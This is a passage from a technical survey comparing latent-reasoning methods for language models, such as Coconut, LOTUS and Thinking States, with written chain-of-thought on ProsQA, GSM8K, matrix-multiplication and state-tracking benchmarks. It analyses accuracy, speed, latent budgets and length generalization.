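But it had to write the shortest path, so the first token committed the model to a branch, as in ProsQA. In a tree, writing the path backwards from an option avoids this choice because every node has only one parent. Hidden vectors beat a written forward path in this experiment, but they might not beat a written search.

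Latent models may also generalize better. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained five versions of a GPT-like model on an extended ProsQA and tested them on longer routes. The direct, written and pause-token models relied on local features of the graph, and did well on problems like those in training but poorly on longer routes. The two latent models expanded the set of reachable nodes at each step and generalized to longer routes, although their training included no intermediate steps.

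### Do the thoughts hold several paths at once?

A model can use its latent thoughts without keeping several paths in them. Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut does keep several, based on what it writes when forced to switch to text partway through. In one problem, Alex belongs to four categories, including lempus. After one thought, the model gave lempus the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from one of the other three categories. A model that had committed to lempus couldn't have done this, so they compared the process to breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one distance from the start before going further.

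Rizvi-Martel and colleagues probed the same kind of model and found the final answer in its thoughts from the beginning. The two findings are compatible if the thoughts already encode the answer but don't determine which route the model will write down. Aswal and colleagues also found the pattern in a pause-as-thought model, so it doesn't depend on passing thoughts from one step to the next.

*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which nodes further from the start tended to gain probability at later latent steps (a rank correlation of 0.83). But steps taken after the correct answer had ranked first were about as likely to harm as to help, with a correction rate of 16.1% and a reversal rate of 15.6%.

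The evidence is stronger for the small models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that their two-layer model's thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next node but a substantial share to its neighbours, even if the model had first learned to write its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that at the first step, their model gave about 50 times as much attention to links it could follow from the starting node as to links it couldn't. By the fourth step, attention had narrowed to the correct route. The model learned much the same search when they changed the training to reward any node at the right distance, rather than only the one on the correct route.

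Cui and colleagues tested whether Coconut explores multiple paths on GSM8K, where it depends more on its latent thoughts. They let a modified Coconut model complete the first part of a solution in latent steps, then sampled 100 written continuations. After one latent step, the continuations produced an average of 28 different answers, compared with 9 after one written step. After five latent steps, the average fell to 16. A true breadth-first search would keep adding candidates, so they concluded that the model drops some options early.

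After one latent step, at least one of the 100 answers was correct on 82% of problems, compared with 62% after a written step. The most common answer was correct on 44% in both cases, so the extra variety didn't improve the final choice. The variety is also weak evidence of an organized search, because a model that is merely less certain would give more varied answers too.

Soft Thinking deliberately mixes several tokens into each input, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the mixture disappears almost immediately, even though several paths should be easiest to find with this method. When they replaced a mixed input in QwQ-32B with its most probable token, the new hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The model's uncertainty at each layer was also nearly the same as with ordinary written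 reasoning.

One reason is that the mixtures were already close to single tokens. Their average entropy was 0.18, about the same as putting 96% of the weight on one token and 4% on another. Many of the less certain mixtures combined punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ideas. But giving 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight didn't help, because the hidden states still ended up close to those for a single token.

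Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blame pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal mixtures led to confident predictions in the last layers. The same network with random weights stayed uncertain, and confidence grew gradually across checkpoints saved during pretraining.

### How far the ProsQA result goes

The size of Coconut's lead depends heavily on the base model and on who trained the written baseline.

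| Base model | Study | Written reasoning | Coconut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Hao and colleagues | 77.5 | 97.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-2 | *Do Latent Tokens Think?* | 77.7 | 96.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2 | Aswal and colleagues | 79.0 | 98.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-2 | Cui and colleagues | 81.0 | 97.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-2 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 85.3 | 99.0 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cui and colleagues | 90.6 | 99.4 | 8.8 |
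| SmolLM2-1.7B | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 98.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 |

The first four written scores could differ by chance, since a score near 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. The 85.3% is harder to explain by chance, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured it on the 300 validation problems they also used to choose the checkpoint, which would raise it a little.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters nearly solves ProsQA using written reasoning, so the large gap applies only to very small models. Latent search may still help larger models, but only harder problems could show a difference, because a latent model with 1.7 billion parameters could gain less than two points on ProsQA.

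The advantage also doesn't extend to every latent method. In Cui and colleagues' tests with GPT-2, CODI scored 80.8% and SIM-CoT 80.6%, about the same as written reasoning. Neither method uses Coconut's curriculum in that comparison, which is consistent with the idea that the curriculum produces most of the advantage.

ProsQA is easier than it looks because the model only has to choose which of two categories fits, without showing a route to it. The program that generates the problems builds two families of nodes and keeps most new nodes from belonging to both, so the model may often be able to answer from a rough sense of which family a category belongs to. Two-layer models that answer directly get about 75% on ProsQA but 48% on the matched trees in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*. The trees' longer routes could account for some of that gap, but the gap suggests that ProsQA contains clues that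 the matched trees remove.

Deleting the thoughts can't distinguish a model that uses such clues from one that searches the graph within its layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call their models' solution a shortcut, but they acknowledge that the models may have learned to do the steps internally. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) offers some evidence for the shortcut. It edits ProsQA problems to change the required route and therefore the correct answer. During training, models became less responsive to these edits once all their reasoning was latent. A model that was still searching the graph should have changed its answer.

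Coconut's high score on ProsQA is therefore mostly evidence for its curriculum. The case for latent search depends on results from two-layer models and artificial graphs, where continuous thoughts are necessary and outperform written paths without using more sequential steps. To show that the advantage comes from the vectors, an experiment would need a written baseline that learns to search and problems that neither model can answer in a single pass.

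## Can latent reasoning match written steps on arithmetic?

On GSM8K, unlike on ProsQA, models do much better with intermediate steps than without them. Latent methods at first fell well short of written reasoning, then caught up in very small models but not in larger ones. In June 2026, a looped model called LOTUS nearly closed the gap at 3 billion parameters, but its written baseline scored lower than the same base model did before any of this training.

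### Level at GPT-2 size, behind at 3 billion

Almost all of these experiments train on GSM8K-Aug, which expands the roughly 7,500 original training problems to about 385,000 and reduces each solution to bare equations such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9". The test set is still the original 1,319 questions. Hao and colleagues got these results with GPT-2:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 ± 0.2 | 25.0 |
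| Coconut | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 8.2 |
| iCoT | 30.0 | 2.2 |
| Pause-as-thought | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Direct answer | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4 ± 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Coconut, no curriculum | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 8.2 |

The controls that matched Coconut on ProsQA fall behind it on arithmetic. The curriculum alone improves on direct answering by 5 points, fixed placeholders add 2.5 more, and feeding hidden states back adds another 10. But iCoT comes within about 4 points of Coconut with no planning budget, so a better curriculum might provide some of the gain that comes from feedback.

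Coconut scores almost 9 points lower than written reasoning, but it also runs about a quarter as many reasoning passes. For a closer comparison, Hao and colleagues trained models that write out their reasoning to skip the first one, two or three steps. These models lost accuracy quickly, while Coconut models that replaced the same steps with latent thoughts lost much less.

Later methods did better at this size but didn't keep up as models grew. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, the LOTUS paper by Fan, Svete and Lee, collects the scores:

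| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Direct answer | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | – |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| SIM-CoT, added to CODI | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| PCCoT | 49.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| KaVa | – | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 ± 0.7 | 57.3 ± 0.2 | 70.0 ± 0.9 |
| LOTUS with CODI's loss | 43.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 70.6 ± 0.2 |

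From GPT-2 to the 3B model, written reasoning gains 29 points, CODI 19 and PCCoT 5. The scores come from several papers with different training set-ups, so differences of a point or two mean little. The table has no 3B score for Coconut because Wei and colleagues, who ran the larger Coconut models, stopped at 1B. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* reports a 3B Coconut score of 45.3%, compared with 72.4% for written reasoning.

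One possible reason for the widening gap is that larger models have learned much more about writing out arithmetic from their pretraining text. Fine-tuning on written solutions builds on that skill, while a model that reasons by feeding its hidden states back in as input can use less of it.

### How LOTUS works

Fan, Svete and Lee designed LOTUS to avoid two common weaknesses of earlier methods: generating latent thoughts one at a time and training them on indirect targets. It refines all its latent positions together and trains each one to predict a particular token of the written solution.

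The input has this layout:

question, start marker, block 1, …, block 6, end marker, answer

Each block stands for one written step and has 25 positions in the Llama models (13 in GPT-2). Position j of block i stands for token j of step i. In the problem about John's grass, the first step is 4 − 2 = 2. If each symbol is one token, the first five positions of block 1 have the targets "4", "−", "2", "=" and "2", and the other 20 have none. The next three steps go into blocks 2 to 4, and the last two blocks have no targets.

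The model reads the question Q once and stores its keys and values. It then runs all the latent positions through its layers repeatedly:

h⁽⁰⁾ = f(E | Q)

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | Q), for t = 1, …, R

Here f is the whole language model, E contains the learned starting vectors for the latent positions, h⁽ᵗ⁾ contains their hidden states after iteration t, and R is 6. Each position can attend to the question and earlier latent positions, so block 2 can use block 1's result and update its own as block 1's improves. Unlike PCCoT, LOTUS doesn't shift its outputs to the next position between passes, so a block always represents the same step.

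The step loss applies the model's output matrix to the final hidden states and penalizes low probabilities for the correct tokens:

L_step = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(Tᵢⱼ | hᵢⱼ⁽ᴿ⁾)

Tᵢⱼ is token j of step i, and N is the number of positions that have a target. The answer loss is the ordinary loss on the answer's tokens, given the question, the final latent states and the answer so far:

L_ans = −(1/|A|) Σₘ log p(Aₘ | Q, h⁽ᴿ⁾, A₍<ₘ₎)

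The total loss is L_ans + 0.05 × L_step. At test time, the model writes its answer from the latent states without first converting them into tokens.

Training follows a version of Coconut's curriculum. It starts with fully written solutions. Each epoch then replaces one more written step with a latent block and adds one more loop, up to six of each. Six blocks are enough for about 99% of the problems. For longer ones, the model writes the remaining steps as text.

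### Why LOTUS needs two losses

The step loss scores every position separately. In effect, it treats the probability of a whole solution as a product:

p(T | Q) = Πᵢ Πⱼ p(Tᵢⱼ | Q)

A model that writes its reasoning instead predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can keep them consistent. In one GSM8K problem, for example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. A solution could start with 3 × 3 = 9 sprints a week or with 3 × 60 = 180 metres a day. If the latent model finds both equally likely, it minimizes the step loss by splitting the third position evenly between "3" and "60" and the fifth evenly between "9" and "180". When each position is considered separately, the model then gives 3 × 3 = 180 the same probability as 3 × 3 = 9.

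The answer loss helps to fix this because the answer depends on all the latent states, so training favours states that together produce 540. But the answer loss alone doesn't determine what any position should contain, so the model gets little guidance on how to break the problem down. Fan, Svete and Lee describe the two losses as complementary, with the step loss making the right tokens available at each position and the answer loss favouring combinations that lead to the right answer.

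The direct test of this account is hard to interpret. The model trained with both losses gave the correct token the highest probability at 70.9% of the positions with targets, compared with only 9.1% for the model trained with the step loss alone. The step loss rewards only predicting those tokens, so a model trained on it should do fairly well even if its steps don't fit together. That model may simply have failed to train properly.

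The accuracy results are clearer. Fan, Svete and Lee varied how they supervised the latent positions in the 3B model, and kept the answer loss throughout:

| Supervision of the latent positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3 |
| CODI's loss at one position | 64.4 |
| Step loss after every iteration | 68.2 |
| Step loss after the last iteration (LOTUS) | 70.0 |
| Separate decoder, used after every iteration | 69.9 |
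| Separate decoder, used after the last iteration | 68.4 |

The step loss adds 6.7 points. A separate decoder, like the one in SIM-CoT, does as well at 3B but much worse in GPT-2, where it scores 35.5% compared with 44.1% for LOTUS. Without any supervision of its latent positions, the looped model still scores slightly above SIM-CoT's 62.3%. But it is still trained with the curriculum, so this doesn't show that it could learn without written solutions.

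### LOTUS's accuracy and speed

Fan, Svete and Lee also tested the 3B models, without further training, on three other sets of word problems. GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into GSM8K questions, MultiArith has easier problems, and SVAMP often includes irrelevant numbers. They measured reasoning time on an H100 GPU, one question at a time.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP | Average of the other three | Reasoning time |
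|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 71.5 | 17.0 | 98.3 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 339 ms |
| CODI | 60.8 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 88 ms |
| SIM-CoT | 62.3 | 14.6 | 98.8 | 74.9 | 62.8 | 163 ms |
| LOTUS | 70.0 | 16.0 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 133 ms |

LOTUS reasons 2.5 times as fast as the model that writes out its steps. It is 2.1 times as fast when the time to read the question and write the answer is included (181 ms versus 384 ms). SIM-CoT's time is misleadingly long because its model ran with add-on weights that slowed every phase, including reading the question. Merging these into the main weights should bring its time close to CODI's 88 ms.

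LOTUS has a higher average than written reasoning on the other three sets, but most of that lead comes from SVAMP, and written reasoning is ahead on GSM-Hard. CODI matches the written average despite trailing by almost 11 points on GSM8K, so the average is weak evidence of how well a method handles longer problems.

In a second experiment, the training solutions were full sentences instead of equations, and each block had 50 positions. LOTUS and written reasoning effectively tied, scoring 68.13% ± 0.77 and 68.41% ± 0.59. LOTUS took 141 ms to reason, while the written model took 964 ms, 6.9 times as long.

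But the model doesn't have to write full sentences. The model trained to write equations is faster and more accurate than the one trained to write sentences, and LOTUS, at 141 ms, is only 2.4 times as fast as the equation model. Full sentences seem to hurt written reasoning in small models. Suleymanzade and colleagues report that the 1B model's accuracy with written reasoning falls from 61.6% with equations to 53.2% with sentences. Two latent methods trained on sentences, KaVa (55.7%) and a parallel version of MUX (57.2%), beat written reasoning with sentences but not with equations.

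### Other methods from 2026

The other recent methods can't be ranked precisely against LOTUS, because they use different base models, data and baselines. It is safer to compare each one with the written model in its own paper:

| Method | Base model | Latent | Written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUX | GPT-2 | 48.1 | 44.1 | +4.0 |
| MUX | Llama 3.2 1B | 56.7 | 61.6 | −4.9 |
| MUX | Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 71.5 | −6.5 |
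| MUX | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 71.7 | −3.6 |
| FLaRe | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 53.8 | 59.7 | −5.9 |
| FLaRe | Llama 3.2 1B | 59.1 | 62.5 | −3.4 |
| FLaRe | Llama 3.2 3B | 65.2 | 72.4 | −7.2 |
| Thinking States | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.2 | 60.5 | −18.3 |

MUX, which trains each thought on a weighted blend of one step's tokens, beats written reasoning in GPT-2 but not in larger models. Its 3B and 8B scores come from single runs. It also relies on CODI's distillation loss, without which the 1B model scored 48.7%. SIM-CoT depends on that loss even more. With only its own step loss, it scored 31.6%, barely above the 30.9% for answering directly.

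FLaRe, which generates its latent thoughts from noise, reached 97% of the accuracy of written chain-of-thought at 3.9 times the speed in its latency test. In the main results, it reached about 95% with the 1B model and 90% with the 3B model. Its training data also included extra solutions and new questions, so its gains over other latent methods don't come only from its design.

Thinking States, the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, does its reasoning while it reads the question. It splits the question into short chunks and, after each one, a small module can write a thought in text. A second module compresses this text into a fixed number of vectors, which are added to the next chunk:

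X̃ᵢ = Xᵢ + Sᵢ

Hᵢ = M(X̃ᵢ | earlier chunks)

Zᵢ₊₁ = T(Hᵢ)

Sᵢ₊₁ = C(Zᵢ₊₁)

Xᵢ is the i-th chunk, and Sᵢ is the compressed thought added to it. M is the main model, and Hᵢ denotes its hidden states near the top layer. T is the one-layer module that writes the thought Z, and C is the compressor. The method is only partly latent because it writes tokens, although they never enter the main model's context.

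In one problem, a bakery makes 10 dozen doughnuts a day and sells them at $2 each, and the model must work out how much it earns in June. The model writes 10 × 12 = 120 after the first clause, 120 × 2 = 240 after the second and 240 × 30 = 7200 at the end. To create training data, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the earliest point in each question where each step could be worked out. Because the correct thoughts are known in advance, training can process all the chunks in parallel. With ten thoughts, a training step became about ten times slower for Coconut but barely slower for Thinking States.

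Most chunks need no thought, which also saves time when the model answers. The model first reads the whole question as if no chunk produced a thought, finds the first chunk that does, and rereads only from there. A question with three thoughts takes four rounds, however many chunks it has.

On GSM8K-style problems, Thinking States was 2.66 times as fast as written reasoning but 18 points less accurate. It still did better than Coconut, which scored 32.7%, no better than the 34.1% for direct answers. Many of Thinking States' errors came from reasoning before the question was clear. One problem describes a building with 15 floors of 8 units, three quarters of them occupied, and only then asks for the number of empty units per floor. The model had already worked out the total number of empty units and answered 30 instead of 2.

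Repeating the question at the start raised accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%. But the researchers did this only for problems the model had got wrong, so the score couldn't have fallen.

Thinking States did much better than written reasoning on tasks where each new fact changes a running state. After training on sequences of up to 20 coin flips, it got 99.0% on sequences of 20 to 100 flips, compared with 38.1% for written reasoning. Because there are only two possible answers, a score that far below 50% suggests the written model often failed to give a valid answer. On questions that required combining two facts, the two methods were equally accurate, and Thinking States was about 1.2 times as fast.

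### How close is LOTUS to a real match?

LOTUS comes closest to written reasoning at 3B, but the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The main comparison gives error bars for LOTUS but not for the written model. With 1,319 questions, a score near 71% has a standard error of about 1.2 points (author's own calculation). The 1.5-point gap could be chance, but the true gap could also be three or four points. The gap also depends on which written baseline is used. At 1B, LOTUS scores 57.3%, close to the written score of 58.4% in its own paper but 4 to 5 points below the 61.6% and 62.5% that other researchers report for written reasoning with the same base model.

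LOTUS also depends on written reasoning, because its training targets are the tokens of written solutions. Its success shows that a model can work out most of a short written solution in parallel, using about one pass per step, while a model that writes out its steps needs one per token. It doesn't show that vectors can represent better reasoning than text can.

LOTUS's results on GSM8K may not extend to harder problems. GSM8K solutions rarely need more than six short steps, and LOTUS fixes its numbers of blocks, positions and loops before training. On harder questions, where a model such as QwQ-32B writes thousands of tokens, LOTUS would need thousands of positions, and probably many more loops if the steps depend on one another. Fan, Svete and Lee tested only maths problems and left making these numbers adaptive to future work.

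The written baseline may be too weak. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Llama 3B model without further training and let it write solutions in its own words. The model scored 75.8%, compared with 71.5% for the written baseline in the LOTUS paper and 70.0% for LOTUS. Prompts and scoring can differ between papers, but training on bare equations may well have made the model worse at these problems. The 8B model's result also suggests this, since its written score after the same kind of training is only 71.7%, hardly better than the 3B model's.

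How LOTUS compares with the untrained model depends on whether compute or waiting time is held equal. LOTUS's six passes over 150 positions take about as much compute as writing 900 tokens, and Tire and colleagues capped solutions at 768 tokens. At equal compute, the untrained model is therefore nearly 6 points ahead. At equal waiting time for a single user, the untrained model could write only about ten tokens, and LOTUS would almost certainly score higher.

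INTACT combines latent and written reasoning. A small added network reads the model's hidden states and produces 16 latent vectors, which follow the question and replace the first few written steps. The original model, whose weights don't change, then writes the rest of the solution. This raised accuracy from 75.8% to 79.3% and cut the total time per problem by 19%. Some of the improvement may have come from reinforcement learning on correct answers, which the untrained model didn't get.

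## Does a larger latent budget keep helping?

If latent steps do useful work, a model should improve with more of them, at least on problems that need more steps. In the published sweeps, accuracy mostly levels off at or before the number of latent steps used in training. Latent models handle longer problems well on some simple, repetitive tasks but fail on longer arithmetic.

### More positions or more loops

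We learn little from varying the number of latent steps if the model doesn't need them. On ProsQA, Cui and colleagues saw almost no change for three of four methods even with no latent steps, so the useful sweeps are on arithmetic.

Extra thoughts did not help Coconut in the GSM8K sweep from *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*. It scored 32.7% with 6 thoughts, 33.5% with 9, 31.3% with 12, 32.4% with 15 and 32.7% with 21. Only the nine-thought model beat the six-thought one, by 0.8 points, though the paper calls this a modest improvement. All five scores are also below the score for answering directly. A Coconut model that benefited from its first six thoughts might benefit more from extra thoughts.

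LOTUS does depend on its latent computation, and it has two budgets that can vary separately: the number of loops and the number of positions in each block. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* tests both on the 3B model, first by changing the budget of a finished model and then by training a new model for each budget. This is GSM8K accuracy with 150 positions:

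| Loops | Model trained with six loops | Separate model for each number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7 | – |
| 2 | 40.0 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 23.2 |
| 4 | 63.5 | 52.6 |
| 5 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| 6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 7 | 69.3 | – |

The drop at seven loops is about nine questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. It also doesn't show that seven loops are too many, because nobody trained a model with seven. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, so the problems may be too short to benefit from more loops.

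The results at low loop counts probably make extra loops look more helpful than they are. The models trained with two or three loops scored lower than both the six-loop model stopped early and the 38.3% for answering directly, so their training probably went wrong. The six-loop model is at a different disadvantage when stopped after two loops, because it never learned to finish that early.

Adding positions helps less, and the gains stop once a block can hold a whole written step:

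| Positions per block | Total positions | Model trained with 25 per block | Separate model for each width | Reasoning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 111 ms |
| 5 | 30 | 59.4 | 67.5 | 120 ms |
| 10 | 60 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 127 ms |
| 25 | 150 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 133 ms |
| 30 | 180 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 136 ms |
| 50 | 300 | 70.5 | – | 141 ms |

Each position's training target is one token of a step, so a step like "4 − 2 = 2" fits in five positions but not in one. That may be why accuracy rises by 18 points from one position to five.

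The two tables together show that, for a given amount of arithmetic, sequential loops raise the score more than extra positions do (author's own calculation). The finished model scores 59.4% with six loops over 30 positions, which take 180 position-passes, but only 40.0% with two loops over 150 positions, which take 300. Extra positions, however, add more points per millisecond of a single user's waiting time. Going from 30 positions to 150 adds 10.6 points and 13 ms, while going from four loops to six adds 6.5 points and roughly 40 ms.

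Thinking States also benefits from depth, gaining almost 20 points of accuracy as the researchers included more of the model's layers in the recurrent loop. Reading the question in larger chunks raised accuracy up to eight tokens per chunk, then lowered it. The researchers think this drop occurs because a large chunk can contain several consecutive steps, and the later ones can't use the full loop.

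More latent capacity can reduce accuracy, as it did when FLaRe's code grew from 8 vectors to 32. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* reports that accuracy had already fallen from 47.1% at 8 vectors to 39.7% at 16. Wang and colleagues gave PLaT one, two or three vectors for each piece of the solution and found no consistent benefit. They caution against assuming that extra latent vectors reliably increase capacity.

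### A different budget for each question

An average can hide differences in how many steps each question needs. *Dynamic K-Head* ran a 1B CODI model, trained with six thoughts, with every number of thoughts from 0 to 12. With six, the model solved 690 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. It solved another 155 with some other number: 125 only with fewer thoughts, 17 only with more, and 13 with either. When six thoughts failed, using fewer was much more likely to help than using more.

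At least one of the 13 latent budgets led to a correct answer on 845 problems (64.1%), slightly above the 62.3% for written reasoning in the same study. But reaching 64.1% requires picking the right budget for each problem after seeing the answers, and with 13 attempts, some answers will be correct by luck. A written-reasoning model would also score higher with 13 attempts.

The researchers then trained a selector, a single linear layer, to choose the budget in advance. It takes the model's hidden state after the question as input and picks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 thoughts. The best budget for each training question is unknown, so they trained the selector on difficulty ratings that a DeepSeek model gave after reading only the question. The loss encourages similar choices for questions with similar ratings, but it doesn't specify that harder questions should get more thoughts.

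| Base model | Method | Accuracy | Average cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Six thoughts | 52.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Selected budget | 54.4 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2 | Six thoughts | 39.8 | 14.2 |
| GPT-2 | Selected budget | 37.7 | 11.6 |

The compute total includes latent thoughts, special markers and all the text that follows. Selection raised the larger model's score by about two points and lowered the smaller model's by about the same amount.

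Much of the saving doesn't require choosing a budget for each question. When the researchers gave the difficulty loss more weight, the selector chose almost the same budget every time, and the Llama model still scored 52.6% using 10.3 tokens. Choosing by question therefore added about 1.8 points, or 24 more correct answers, and used 1.7 more tokens.

The selector also didn't assign large budgets to harder test sets. On three other sets of word problems, it averaged 2.2 to 2.7 thoughts and never chose eight, even though the model solved only 13.1% of GSM-Hard.

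A small latent budget may not mean less reasoning, because the model can continue in text. In one problem, Tom starts with 50 trees, plants 10 a year and cuts down 2 a year for ten years, and then 30% of the trees die. The GPT-2 version chose a single latent thought, then wrote out the intermediate results (80 new trees, 130 in total, 39 dead) before answering 91. That took 28 tokens of text. In some of the problems that CODI solved with fewer latent thoughts, written steps may likewise have replaced the missing latent ones.

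### Longer chains of arithmetic

GSM8K's problems are too short to show much about how latent reasoning performs on longer chains. *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning* (Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka, presented at an AAAI 2026 event on logical and symbolic reasoning) introduces a benchmark called MATMUL, in which the model multiplies three or four 2 × 2 matrices of small integers. Each extra matrix adds a step.

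In one four-matrix example, the first two matrices are [−9, 2; 8, −2] and [2, 6; −1, −8], with semicolons separating the rows. The top-left entry of their product is (−9 × 2) + (2 × −1) = −20, and the whole product is [−20, −70; 18, 64]. A model can multiply this result by the third matrix and then by the fourth, or it can multiply the last two matrices and then combine the two products. Both routes give the same answer, whose largest entry is −6,930. There are two valid orders for three matrices and five for four, so the benchmark can also test whether a model benefits from seeing several solutions.

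The researchers trained each method on 400,000 problems and tested it on 1,000. The table shows accuracy when every training problem came with one solution:

| Method | Llama 1B, three matrices | Llama 1B, four matrices | GPT-2, three matrices | GPT-2, four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 60.5 | 92.2 | 43.9 |
| Direct answer | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iCoT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
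| Coconut | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distillation, no thoughts | 21.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the same study, CODI scored 52.4% on GSM8K at 1B parameters, compared with 55.3% for written reasoning. The latent thoughts contributed little to that score, since a model trained with CODI's kind of distillation but no latent thoughts did almost as well. On three matrices, CODI was 74 points behind written reasoning.

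A fourth matrix adds eight multiplications and four additions to a problem, and it also makes the numbers larger. In the example, the largest entry grows from 70 to 490 to 6,930 as the matrices are multiplied from left to right. Written reasoning also lost 37 points, so the fall from three matrices to four doesn't measure the effect of chain length alone. The gap at three matrices is stronger evidence because written reasoning had almost no trouble there.

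The researchers blame the training signal. Coconut's curriculum removes direct supervision from more and more steps, and CODI's distillation applies at only one position. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found something similar inside CODI on problems that repeat a polynomial calculation. On chains of two or three steps, CODI formed every intermediate result, but on longer chains it formed mainly the later ones. LOTUS, SIM-CoT and MUX provide a target for each step, so they might do better on MATMUL, but the comparison doesn't include them.

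For the test with several solutions, GPT-4.1 wrote two to five different solutions for each of 100,000 GSM8K questions. The models trained on either one fixed solution per question or a random one each epoch. Using random solutions raised the 1B written model's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.3%, but CODI fell from 24.8% to 24.1% and Coconut from 18.6% to 16.1%. On three matrices, written reasoning fell from 97.2% to 95.6% and CODI from 23.5% to 18.9%.

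The explanation offered for CODI is that its thoughts are always the same for a given question, while the teacher's hidden state changes with the solution. So the student may learn an average that matches none of the teacher's states. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Coconut, which has no teacher, also lost accuracy on GSM8K.

Latent methods also fall behind on harder word problems. Wang and colleagues trained 1B models on longer mathematical solutions and tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Written reasoning scored 16.2%, CODI 7.7%, Coconut 5.2% and PLaT 2.5%. On GSM8K, with models trained on short equations, CODI had scored higher than written reasoning, 54.6% to 50.0%.

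Making the model larger doesn't remove the need for intermediate steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the leading models of the time could do only a few additions in a row without written reasoning, with similar results for chains of 2 × 2 matrices. Those models had no latent training, and according to the paper, models could in theory learn the task.

### Longer chains of simple steps

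Results are very different when the problem repeats one simple operation. The two latent models in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* were trained on graph routes of 3 to 6 links and still did best on routes of 7 to 12 links, where written reasoning did worst.

The two latent models had only six thoughts each, so on the longest routes each thought had to cover about two links. Accuracy hardly changed with five, six or seven thoughts for the model that had to answer from its thoughts alone. The other model, which could still access the question, was less accurate with five.

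The written model failed partly because it used a shortcut to pick its first step. In the training graphs, the correct next node tended to have fewer incoming links and more outgoing ones than the alternatives. When the researchers reversed this pattern without changing the answer, the written model often chose the wrong first step, while the latent models were hardly affected. The written model's training solutions also never included a search, as in the original ProsQA, and it had to write longer proofs than any in its training data.

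Thinking States also outperformed written reasoning on coin flips at other training lengths, and on a second task in which the model tracks several variables through updates such as b = b + a. The researchers trained 0.5B models on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 operations and tested them on sequences of up to 100.

| Task | Longest training sequence | Written reasoning | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|
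| Coin | 10 | 12.4 | 98.4 |
| Coin | 20 | 38.1 | 99.0 |
| Coin | 40 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| Variables | 10 | 6.8 | 33.8 |
| Variables | 20 | 35.5 | 87.2 |
| Variables | 40 | 87.8 | 97.7 |

Thinking States reasons as it reads, so its budget grows with the length of the problem, while Coconut, CODI and LOTUS have fixed budgets. It is also only partly latent, so its success supports recurrence more than reasoning without words. Written reasoning improved quickly with longer training examples, which suggests that much of its poor performance came from lengths it had not been trained on.

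Flipping a coin or following a link is the same operation at step 5 and step 50, so a model that learns it once can repeat it. Multiplying matrices, however, requires exact arithmetic on ever larger numbers. This difference may explain why latent models did well on some long problems and badly on others, though the experiments also differ in their models and training.

### Compared with longer written reasoning

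Written reasoning doesn't improve indefinitely either. According to *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), longer reasoning often raises accuracy, but it can also simply be wasteful or turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how accuracy rises with length at first, then falls as models start to repeat themselves. It suggests that repeated self-revision, rather than length itself, may cause the decline.

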